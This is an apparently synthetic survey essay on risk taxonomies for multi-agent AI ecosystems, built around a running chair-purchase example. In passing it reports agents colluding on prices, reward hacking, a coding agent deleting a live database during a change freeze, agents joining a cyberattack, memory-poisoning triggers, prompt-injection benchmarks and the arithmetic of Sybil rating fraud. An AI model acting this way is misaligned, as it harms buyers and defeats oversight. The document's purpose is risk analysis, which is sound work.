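# Risk taxonomies for multi-agent AI ecosystems and the links between their risk domains

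## What an agent ecosystem is and how its risks are described

An agent ecosystem is a population of AI agents with different owners, together with the protocols, registries, markets and rules the agents share. A risk taxonomy for such an ecosystem sorts the ways it can go wrong, including those that no single owner causes or could prevent. Both definitions depend on what counts as an agent, and people use that word loosely.

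In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "agent" only for systems that run a loop. A large language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or a database, and the result returns to the model as input for the next step. Under this definition, a system that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent, however capable its model. The surrounding software also affects risk because developers can build approval checkpoints into it, so two agents that run the same model may differ greatly in what they can do without a person's approval.

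Agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect what the others do or know. They can do this through direct messages, but a shared folder or calendar is enough, so an office can end up with a multi-agent system without planning to. Each running copy of an agent counts as a separate agent because it holds its own context and acts on its own.

The agents in an ecosystem belong to different owners. Each agent acts for a principal, which is a person or organisation, and deals with counterparties, which are other agents or their principals. A company that owns every agent in a system can inspect or stop any of them, but each owner in an ecosystem can inspect or stop only its own agents.

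### One purchase, step by step

For example, an office manager might tell an agent to buy twenty desk chairs for no more than $3,000.

The buyer's agent first has to find a seller. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. A seller's agent that uses it publishes an agent card, a short machine-readable file with its name, skills, address and login method. Other agents can fetch the card from a fixed location on the seller's website or from a registry, which works as a directory (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The buyer's agent searches a registry, reads the skills on several cards and picks a candidate.

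A card is the seller's own description of itself, so the buyer's agent next checks the seller's record. A2A covers the card, the task, the messages about the task and the finished output, but not a history of past conduct. Another party has to keep that history in a reputation system, a shared record of deliveries, complaints and ratings that agents consult when deciding whom to deal with.

Before ordering, the buyer's agent calls a delivery-cost calculator that many buyers and sellers share. An agent can connect to such a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how AI systems connect to outside tools and data. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, MCP is meant to replace the custom connector that developers previously had to write for every data source.

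The order is an A2A task with an identification number, and it passes through states such as "submitted", "working", "input required" and "completed". The buyer's agent can follow those states and read the result, but it cannot see the seller's model, tools, memory or plan. Payment comes last. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with a tokenised version of the consumer's preferred card, in which a substitute number replaces the real one, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

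By the time the chairs ship, the office manager has relied on a registry, a reputation system, a calculator, a payment network and a stranger's agent. A different organisation may run each one, and the manager may have chosen only the card.

### Words for what goes wrong

If the buyer's agent writes its order in ordinary prose and leaves out the delivery address, the seller's agent may fill in the address of the company's head office. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney without naming the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

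They analyze such cases using causal terms for the conditions of a deployment, the failure that follows, and the harm that results. They place each kind of safeguard at the point in this sequence where it acts.

| Term | Meaning | In the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | A condition that makes a failure more likely without being a failure itself | The agents exchange orders as free text |
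| Failure mode | A specific way in which the system can go wrong | The seller's agent guesses a missing address |
| Consequence | The harm that follows | Twenty chairs arrive at the wrong building |
| Prevention control | Removes the risk factor or interrupts its path to failure | An order form with required fields, so that a blank address halts the task at "input required" |
| Recovery control | Detects a failure under way and limits the harm | A period in which the buyer can cancel before dispatch |
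| Assurance activity | Checks that the other controls work | Test orders with fields left blank on purpose |
| Foundational control | Supplies infrastructure on which other controls depend | A log of orders that both sides can read |

Separating risk factors from failure modes is useful in practice. Two firms can exchange free-text orders for years without a mishap, so an auditor who finds the practice has a reason to look closer but has not yet found a fault. A single risk factor can also lead to several failure modes. Free text can let a wrong price through or leak one customer's data to another, and a form with fixed fields reduces several of these failures at once. How much control is justified depends on the harm. A misdirected delivery is a nuisance if it contains a chair but may be fatal if it contains medicine, so Reid and colleagues offer a range of controls for each failure without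 prescribing any.

They also address who can apply each control, which in an ecosystem is often someone other than the victim. A buyer and seller can agree on an order form between themselves. But suppose the seller earned its good record through a Sybil attack, by registering several false identities that vouch for one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the department's summary of the study it commissioned, lists two preventive measures: limiting each person to one root credential and tying every identity to the principal behind it. Whoever runs the identity infrastructure controls both measures, and the office manager cannot apply either.

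### Why testing agents one by one is not enough

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources starts from the premise that a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable. For example, every agent in the chair purchase could pass every test its owner could devise, and the system could still be unsafe or unreliable. There are several reasons to accept this premise.

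Some failures arise only when agents interact. If one seller's agent raises the price of a chair by a dollar and a rival's agent matches the rise instead of undercutting it, both prices can keep rising without any message between the agents or any instruction to collude. This pattern cannot appear when either agent is tested without its rival. Failures between agents are common even when all the agents have the same goal. Cemri and colleagues, whose results Reid and colleagues cite, traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination, such as an agent withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

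The department calls such failures entirely new in one passage but concedes in another that none of them are new. The two statements are consistent if "new" means new compared with the failures of a single agent. Human traders have long matched prices and faked reviews. Software does these things faster and on a larger scale, and leaves people fewer chances to intervene.

Faults also spread between agents. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a shared digital environment. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and become corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. Taking a file name at face value is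 a small error for an agent working alone, but here it redirected the whole group's work.

Another risk is monoculture, in which many agents rely on the same model or component and the usual benefit of a second opinion is lost. Suppose three agents check a contract, and each misses a hidden fee one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss the fee one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and the same wording misleads them all, all three miss it one time in ten, so the two extra checks add nothing. Changing supplier helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they chose at random among three wrong options.

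Tests of single agents are still useful. Barrak, whom Reid and colleagues also draw on, studied a pipeline in which one agent planned, one executed and one criticised. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A more reliable planner would therefore have prevented many of the failures. But the same result suggests that a later critic can't be relied on to catch the planner's mistakes, and only a test of the whole pipeline could have revealed that.

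### Deployment in 2026

So far, little of this describes the systems in use inside firms. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found two dominant patterns. Many organisations give staff internal agents for coding, research or scheduling, where a person or a program can check the output. Some also use agents to deal with customers, but confine them to narrow jobs such as processing documents or answering queries from a handbook.

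Deliberate coordination between agents was rare in both. Coding tools start several worker agents in parallel, and customer-service systems often have a router that passes a query to a specialist, usually in a single hand-off with the full context. Suppliers already sell software to coordinate agents across departments, but the researchers had not seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. Their evidence comes from conversations with a selection of firms, so it is better for showing what is typical than for ruling out exceptions.

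Consumers face fewer obstacles because they don't need a risk department's approval to install agents such as OpenClaw or Hermes, which pursue open-ended requests with little supervision. Such agents have begun using companies' customer services. A firm that believes it runs one chatbot for human customers may therefore already be part of a multi-agent system, interacting with an agent it knows nothing about.

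The best figures on agent activity come from shopping, where agent orders have grown quickly from almost nothing but are still a small share of the total. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention firm's network of merchants, put agent orders over the Black Friday weekend at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports that autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million of agent orders that weekend. That would be about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments Stripe handled over the same weekend a year earlier.

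Far more people let AI advise them on shopping than let it pay. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91% in a year. This measure includes shoppers who ask an assistant for advice and then buy the product themselves. According to survey figures in Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026), 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, and 23% trust it to handle transactions. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, described the same gap in September in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

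The way agents check out matters more for risk than their share of sales. In the week of Black Friday, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through the store's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in forms as a shopper would, and 20% went through a commerce protocol. In early September, the web pages had accounted for 15%. Between those dates, Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent that uses store pages and that placed 53% of agent orders in the last week of November. Most agent purchases therefore skip the registry and agent card in the chair example, and may involve no seller's agent at all, although the full sequence is technically possible today. To the store, these purchases also look much like the automated traffic its defences exist to block.

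### What a taxonomy is for

Much of the ecosystem is still being built, so lists of possible failures have to serve in place of the accident records that older industries use. The most obvious use of such a list is to point out risks that a firm may have overlooked. For example, an entry for monoculture could lead a firm that has tested its purchasing agent for bad answers to also ask how many of its competitors run the same model.

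A taxonomy can also identify who should act. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share, from a single owner to the open internet, because that determines whose controls can address a failure. If no existing party can address it, the taxonomy entry marks a gap for governments or standards bodies to fill. Other gaps are scientific. For instance, existing benchmarks measure how readily an agent gives in to a group's wrong answer, but not whether the agent can later be talked out of that answer, which was the difficulty with the phantom contact list.

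Common categories also make evidence comparable. The contact list is a single episode and Barrak's pipeline is a measurement, but both concern errors that pass from agent to agent. Together, they show that the failure is real, but its frequency outside experiments is still unknown. The catalogue cannot supply that frequency, and Reid and colleagues describe theirs as a selection.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of categories. One workable division has four domains, and the chair purchase involves all of them: trust (is the seller who it appears to be?), economics (did competition set the price?), security (has anyone tampered with the calculator?) and governance (who is responsible for a bad order?). The domains are linked by interdependencies, which are causal links by which a change in one domain alters the likelihood or severity of failure in another. For example, if false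 identities inflate a seller's rating, that trust failure becomes an economic one when thousands of buyers' agents consult the same rating and pay a seller that has no chairs.

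## How risk taxonomies divide the field

Each published taxonomy has its own principle for grouping failures, and none uses the four domains of trust, economics, security and governance. Someone who sorts failures by mechanism might group two sellers' agents that match each other's price rises with two warehouse robots that block each other in a doorway, because in both cases the agents are reacting to each other. Someone who sorts by the agents' goals would separate the two cases, because the robots share a goal while the sellers ought to be rivals. This choice matters in practice because people tend to look for one remedy per group.

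### By incentives

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal and still fail to reach it. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This includes overfishing a lake as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically between agents that should be competing.

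Miscoordination can occur without bad intent. In one experiment, researchers trained one driving model on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, but the trained pair failed in 31.

To illustrate conflict, Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which helps the user but harms the restaurants and other diners. They expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with the common good. The main advantage of sorting risks by incentives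 is that it separates problems that technical progress may solve from those it may aggravate.

The authors add a second list, of seven risk factors.

| Risk factor | Meaning | One of their case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs to know | Agents that learn to manipulate a financial market |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group's behaviour | False claims that spread through a chain of models |
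| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choice of agents, favours bad conduct | Pricing software at German petrol stations |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops | The "flash crash" of American share prices in 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises or build a reputation | Automated military retaliation |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a group with new goals or abilities | Several safe models that together get round safeguards |
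| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new attacks and weak points | An attack that infects one agent after another |

A factor on one list can lead to different failures on the other because the factors are largely independent of what the agents want. Suppose a buyer's agent cannot see how many chairs are in a warehouse. If the warehouse agent belongs to the same company as the buyer's agent, the likely result is miscoordination, such as an order for chairs that are already gone. If it belongs to an outside seller, the seller may hide the shortage to win the order, which is conflict. A shared stock list solves the first problem but may not solve the second, because the seller has a reason to falsify it.

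Three failure modes and seven risk factors give 21 possible combinations, but some failures fit none of them. In their table of thirteen case studies, Hammond and colleagues assign no failure mode to five, including the flash crash and the infectious attack. They explain that some failures come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, whatever the agents' goals, and they discuss these under the risk factors. They therefore use "failure mode" more narrowly than Reid and colleagues do, and "risk factor" more broadly, to include failures such as a successful attack on a network of agents.

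### By pattern over time

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin consider only risks that emerge from interaction and could harm a large part of society. They drew 17 such risks from earlier research, a typology of emergent behaviour and two scenarios of their own, about an electricity grid and a welfare system. They then grouped the risks into seven categories.

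| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Start-up | Initial signal propagation |
| Limit | Collective quality deterioration; strong coupling; herding; strategic misalignment |
| Exit | Emergent distrust |
| Communication | Inadequate communication; observation sensitivity; uncontrollable communication |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; power imbalance; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Mismanagement of shared resources; discriminatory allocation |
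| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; lack of system-level safety; chaotic negative behaviour |

The start-up, limit and exit categories group risks by stage in a system's life. At start-up, agents may copy an early mistake and build on it. Limit risks are harmful patterns that the system settles into later, such as herding, in which different agents converge on the same bad choice. These patterns are stable, so they do not go away with time.

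An exit risk arises when some agents decide that leaving is their best option. Darius and colleagues present it as an addition to the risks Hammond and colleagues cover. In a marketplace for chairs, for example, buyers' agents might conclude that the ratings are worthless and go elsewhere. Each departure would be reasonable, but it would leave fewer honest ratings for the remaining buyers, giving them a reason to leave too.

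Most of the other categories describe relationships between agents, so the taxonomy is not organized by time alone. The evidence for these categories also varies. For power imbalance, the authors cite an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which copies of one language model played a naming game. Once a minority that used a different name reached a critical size, the whole population adopted that name. For inadequate communication, they cite two simulated agents that had to collect items without exchanging messages. The agents chased each other around instead of splitting up. Limiting what agents can say to each other can therefore make them coordinate worse, even though too much opaque communication is a risk in the same category.

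The last category, "meta-risks", covers risks that do no harm by themselves but combine simpler risks into something worse. The clearest example is "lack of system-level safety", which means that safe agents can form an unsafe system. It fits awkwardly beside herding or tacit collusion because it describes how the listed risks can interact, rather than a separate risk. But including it does give combined failures their own category, which the other taxonomies lack.

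Darius and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not represent every field in which agents interact and does not address prevention. They are also unsure how much more coherent a taxonomy of such risks can become.

### By what needs protection

A defender may care more about what to defend than about how a failure unfolds. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) propose four layers in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*. They call these layers the 4C framework and compare them to a human body, social life, mind and system of government. Their running example is a team of agents that handles cyber incidents. One agent sorts alerts, another gathers logs, a third applies a fix, and an oversight agent must approve any drastic step.

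- **Core** covers what an agent runs on, including its memory, tools and permissions. An attacker who plants the false memory that a computer is already isolated can stop the agents from isolating it.
- **Connection** covers communication and trust between agents. An impostor that poses as the oversight agent can approve a harmful step.
- **Cognition** covers beliefs, goals and plans. An agent rewarded for speed may learn to close incident reports without solving the problem.
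- **Compliance** covers law, policy and accountability. If the logs are poor, no one can establish afterwards who authorised a shutdown.

A mistaken shutdown could begin in any of the four layers, so a company that secures only its software and passwords leaves part of the system unprotected. The layers also require different skills. Security engineers can restrict permissions, but lawyers and managers have to decide which actions need human approval.

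Abuadbba and colleagues call the framework conceptual and leave metrics and tests for later work. The framework also has no economic layer. Two sellers' agents with sound software, authentic messages and accurate beliefs could still keep prices high. Compliance is the closest fit for this failure, but it applies only if a law or policy forbids what the agents did.

### By individual threat

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) produced the most detailed scheme, a list of 193 threats, in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They started with an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems, then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each component and explain how each threat differed from those facing a single AI system. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed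 the resulting 1,700 or so candidates. The final threats fall into nine categories. Three concern what enters or leaves an agent (injection, memory poisoning and data leakage), and two concern whom agents trust (trust exploitation, and identity and provenance). The other four cover tool use, workflow design, timing and monitoring problems, and non-determinism.

The entries can be very specific. One covers systems that carry out a request automatically if nobody rejects it by a deadline. An attacker can submit a dangerous request on a Friday with a two-hour limit, and the system will execute it before anyone returns on Monday. Broad categories such as "Compliance" or "commitment and trust" would not lead an auditor to check what happens when an approval request expires.

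The authors used the list to compare sixteen security frameworks, which are sets of guidance for building or assessing AI systems. They scored each framework against every threat on a three-point scale and treated an average of 2 as the minimum to expect. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism, with an average of 1.231. This category covers agents that may act differently when given the same input, so passing a test once guarantees little. Data leakage was next, at 1.340. Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

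The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. It also led for the design phase, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led for development and operation. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework covered a majority of any category. The two results are compatible if 65.3% is a share of the maximum score. On a scale from 1 to 3, it would correspond to an average of 1.96, just short of the expected minimum. A framework that addressed none of the threats would then still score 33%, so the percentages would overstate coverage.

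The scores also depend on how finely the authors divided the threats. If they had split one threat into five entries, a framework that didn't cover it would have lost five times as many points for that gap. The ranking may therefore help a company choose which framework to read first, but a small difference in score is weak evidence of how much risk a framework removes.

### The four-domain scheme

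The division into trust, economics, security and governance combines such schemes and is not taken from any one of them. It groups risks by the kind of arrangement that has failed: the means by which strangers rely on each other (trust), the market in which they trade (economics), the defences against attackers (security), or the rules that make someone responsible (governance).

| Domain | What falls in it | Nearest published categories |
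|---|---|---|
| Trust | Identity, reputation and delegation | Commitment and trust; emergent distrust; Connection; identity and provenance |
| Economics | Prices, contracts, shared resources and choices that coincide | Conflict and collusion; herding; resource management |
| Security | Attacks, and the spread of attacks and errors between agents | Multi-agent security; Core; most of the 193 threats |
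| Governance | Attribution of actions, authority over agents and oversight | Compliance |

The right-hand column shows why a synthesis is useful. The 4C framework has a category for governance but none for markets. Hammond and colleagues treat markets at length but discuss governance mainly as a response to the risks, so they do not include a gap in authority among their failure modes. Darius and colleagues cover herding and collusion but have no category for deliberate attacks. Tracing a failure from a registry's rules through an attack to a market price requires a single scheme that covers governance, attacks and markets.

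### One fraud under every scheme

A chair seller could carry out a Sybil attack on a reputation system by creating a thousand fake agents to report excellent deliveries, then winning contracts from buyers' agents that rank sellers by their record. Attacks of this kind already occur. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them on public blockchains. On Ethereum, 81% of the properly registered agents that offered a service had received feedback that looked like the work of Sybil identities. This was the highest share for any type of agent there, and these were the agents that buyers were most likely to choose. The feedback does not prove that the agents' owners arranged it, but arranging it would be cheap. *AgentValve* (2026) puts the median cost of pushing a score past a trust threshold between $0.0027 and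 $0.055, depending on the blockchain.

Large numbers of agents run by few people are also easy to find. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals for more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. That is almost 90 agents per identified person, although owning many agents is not in itself fraud.

| Principle of division | Where the fake seller belongs |
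|---|---|
| Incentives | Collusion, with information asymmetries, commitment and trust, and multi-agent security as risk factors |
| Pattern over time | Start-up, then limit, then exit |
| What needs protection | Connection, and also Compliance |
| Individual threat | Identity and provenance, and also trust exploitation |
| Four domains | Trust, economics, security and governance |

The first row depends on how one counts agents. If the seller runs a thousand copies of an agent, there are a thousand agents secretly working together at the buyers' expense. Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion, since their definition includes agents whose interests coincide. But the seller may need only one agent. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single language-model agent that runs many seller identities and words each fraudulent listing differently. One agent cannot collude with itself, so this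 case is closer to conflict between a deceiver and its victims, even though the buyers see the same false identities in both cases.

When risks are sorted by their pattern over time, the fraud changes category as it proceeds, because false ratings mislead the first buyers, later buyers follow them, and some eventually leave the marketplace. In the 4C framework, the obvious entry is identity spoofing under Connection, but it fits imperfectly because spoofing means posing as an agent that others already trust, and the seller's fakes are strangers. The advice for that layer fits better, since Abuadbba and colleagues recommend treating many identical claims that lack independent checks as a warning sign.

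The case falls in all four domains of the synthesis, so the domains overlap. The seller's record no longer predicts its conduct (trust), contracts go to a worse supplier (economics), someone has manipulated a shared system (security), and no one has tied the thousand identities to the person behind them (governance).

Because the domains overlap, a regulator who added up the incidents in each one would count this fraud four times. The overlap can also leave responsibility unclear, since the marketplace's fraud team and its identity team may each expect the other to act.

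The overlap is useful for tracing causes because the four labels refer to different steps. A registry lets one person open a thousand accounts, the seller exploits this, the ratings lose their meaning, and buyers choose badly. If an analyst classifies each step instead of the whole case, most of the double counting disappears. The analyst can then investigate each possible interdependency in the sequence.

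Links between risk domains remain only possible until someone tests them. A case can fall into two domains simply because their definitions are loose, so to establish a link, an investigator has to change one step and observe the next. For example, a seller might exploit a weak registry to create many identities, inflate its ratings and win contracts from honest sellers. If a limit on identities returned those contracts to honest sellers, the weak registry would have been one of the causes. If the buyers' agents had chosen on price alone, the false ratings would not have harmed them, although the seller would still have manipulated the ratings. The strength of a link can also depend on design. *AgentValve* points out that a marketplace that allows larger payments to sellers with better reputations exposes buyers to losses with no fixed limit.

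### Gaps and overlaps

Comparing lists of possible failures reveals gaps, though no one can prove that a list is complete. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies threats missing from an established industry guide. In one, an agent that checks messages from several others confuses their roles. Another arises when an operator paraphrases messages between agents to disrupt any secret code, because this safeguard can also remove context that the receiving agent needs.

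The four domains also have gaps. The two driving models failed without any deception, trade or attacker. Their failure could count as a governance problem because no one had set a common rule, but governance would then risk becoming a category for whatever fits nowhere else. A single agent's false beliefs have no obvious domain until they affect someone else, whereas the 4C framework places them under Cognition.

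Risk categories commonly overlap, even when their labels look distinct. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The same month, Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, reportedly destroyed files after misreading a failed command. Abuadbba and colleagues classify the Replit case under Cognition and the Gemini case under Compliance. The reverse would be at least as natural, since Replit's agent broke a rule and Google's acted on a false belief. Both incidents involve belief and authority, and the definitions give no rule for which should take precedence.

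Finer categories do not remove the difficulty. The list by Nguyen and colleagues has two separate entries about suggestions that run tools without the user's knowledge, one among gaps in what users can see and the other among problems with tool selection.

### Would two people classify a case the same way?

A scheme is hard to use for shared records if two trained people sort the same cases differently. The standard test has them classify a set of cases independently and then corrects their agreement for chance. For example, if two people sort 100 cases into four domains and both use each domain equally often, they would agree on about 25 by chance. If they agree on 70, their corrected agreement is (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.6, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When domains overlap, a fairer test would have each person decide separately whether a case belongs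 to each domain.

Work on agent safety has relied on weaker checks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and five related resources. The first author marked which of ten risk categories each one covered. Three language models then reviewed the 450 marks and suggested no change to 99.1% of them. The authors warn against reading this as agreement between independent coders. The models could see the first author's marks, which probably made them more likely to agree. The 193-threat list had only one reviewer, so it is also unclear whether independent coders would agree on it.

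### Does a shared label make evidence comparable?

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models, current in early 2026, on four benchmarks to check how well the test results agree. AgentHarm consists of openly harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads. ODCV-Bench gives agents a target and an incentive to break rules to reach it.

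The researchers found no sign that the four benchmarks rank models in a similar order, as they would if all four measured one general quality called safety. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.10. Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time (p = 0.94). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules least often on ODCV-Bench, at 12%, but every AgentDojo attack against it succeeded.

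The calculation used the eleven models with complete results. Ten of them scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly separated them, and the finding depends mainly on the other three benchmarks. With so few models, the finding also doesn't rule out some agreement between the rankings.

Tests in the same risk category can produce opposite results. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both belong to "indirect prompt injection", but GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores to capable agents following every instruction they read, but this does not explain why the same models resisted every attack in InjecAgent. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because the rankings from four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces agreed closely with one another. Each test probably measures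 something real, but readers cannot tell what it is from the shared label.

A record of evidence therefore needs to include the test conditions as well as the risk category. Li and colleagues describe benchmarks along six axes:

- where the pressure to misbehave comes from
- how realistic the environment is
- which tools the agent has
- how the test decides what is unsafe
- whether it judges single actions or broader tendencies
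- whether it also measures useful work

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, also gives each study several labels, which cover the attacker's position, the system's configuration, the point of interaction, the path of the attack and the resulting system-level risk. This makes overlap easier to handle because no study has to fit into a single category.

Such detailed coding can also show where research is thin. Of the 44 evaluation studies in *SoK*, 42 test an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also test a defence. A category with many benchmarks can still have gaps. Multi-agent risk has nine dedicated benchmarks in the catalogue by Li and colleagues, more than any other category, but all nine use isolated test environments and agents with a restricted set of tools, and none tests how failures cascade between agents in a live deployment.

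## Trust: identity, reputation and delegation between agents

Trust is a belief about how a counterparty will behave, while trustworthiness is how it actually behaves. An honest chair seller with no track record is trustworthy, but few buyers will trust it. A fraudster with a thousand fake ratings is trusted but not trustworthy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the term "trust calibration" for matching the trust placed in an agent to its true capabilities.

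Agents lose out when they trust each other too little or too much. Suppose a buyer's agent gains $100 from a good order and loses $900 from a bad one, so an order is worthwhile only if the seller delivers more than 90% of the time. If the seller delivers 95% of the time, an order is worth $50 on average, but an agent that estimates 85% will turn it down. If the seller delivers 80% of the time and the agent estimates 95%, it will order and lose $100 on average.

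Too little trust is harder to notice than too much, because no one complains about a purchase that never happened. A security breach can cause it by making buyers wary of honest sellers too. Trust between agents can also harm others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which sellers' agents agreed on minimum prices at the buyers' expense.

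An agent deciding whether to delegate a task also has to judge its own ability, since the alternative is often to do the task alone. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, which could lead an agent to keep tasks it should delegate.

### From admission to settlement

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides trust problems into five stages of a delegated task, each of which requires trust in something different.

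Before dealing with an agent, a buyer has to judge its **identity and capability**. A seller may advertise a powerful model and run a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues cite LLMmap, a technique that identifies the model behind a service from its answers, as evidence that the advertised and actual models can differ. A verified identity would not expose the substitution, because it proves who controls an account, not how well the agent works.

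**Delegated authority** can fail even when every agent has permission for its own step. Suppose the office manager's agent hires a specialist to find the best price, and the specialist sends the firm's floor plan and staff numbers to forty sellers, which the manager would never have approved. Tomašev and colleagues blame such failures partly on a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that an agent carries out without scrutiny. In a long chain, each agent passes a misunderstanding on to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge requests that are technically permissible but ambiguous in context. Legal responsibility for the result is a matter of governance.

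**Information** can be false even if the agent using it is honest and authorised. In experiments that Zhu and colleagues review, a few false entries in an agent's long-term memory made it choose what an attacker wanted when a particular trigger appeared. The agent otherwise behaved normally, so a routine test is unlikely to reveal the problem.

**Collective decisions** add the risk that agents treat agreement as evidence that they are right. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

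At **settlement**, the parties have to agree on who did what and who gets paid. An agent can deny having taken part, or several agents can claim credit for work they revised in turn. A mistake here also affects later tasks. If a seller wins a dispute it should have lost, it keeps its good rating, and the next buyer admits it because of that rating.

Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting a profile across the five stages instead of a single trust score. An agent with a spotless payment record could get a good average score even if it habitually exceeds its authority.

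### How a reputation score is built

In practice, buyers' agents often do rely on a single score. It takes shape in steps:

1. A registry gives the agent an identity to which records can attach.
2. After each task, someone measures the agent's performance. The system in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses completion rate, timeliness, resources contributed and the consistency of the agent's records.
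3. The client submits a rating, sometimes with proof of payment.
4. A formula combines the ratings. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents, offers a plain average. Older systems for peer-to-peer networks, such as EigenTrust, combine participants' scores for one another into a global score, as *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) explains.
5. A buyer's agent compares the result with a minimum score or with rival sellers' scores.

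Even honest ratings can produce a meaningless result. In ERC-8004, reviewers can enter almost any number and label it as they like. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that some reviewers scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, and that hundreds of entries recorded revenue. A score can also mislead when a buyer applies it to a different task. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose skill at debugging is little evidence of its reliability in security audits.

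### Reversing a ranking with fake ratings

Dishonest participants can distort a reputation score by creating fake identities, filing false reports about real dealings or sabotaging a rival's reputation, and one attacker can do all three. ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can do so from another account.

Suppose seller A has 20 ratings of 92 and seller B has 10 ratings of 80. Buyers' agents choose the seller with the higher score. B's owner wants to reverse the ranking, and can either praise B or denigrate A.

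| How the registry combines ratings | Fake ratings needed to lift B above A | Fake ratings needed to sink A below B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with no limit on values | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, with values from 0 to 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Median, with values from 0 to 100 | 11 | 20 |

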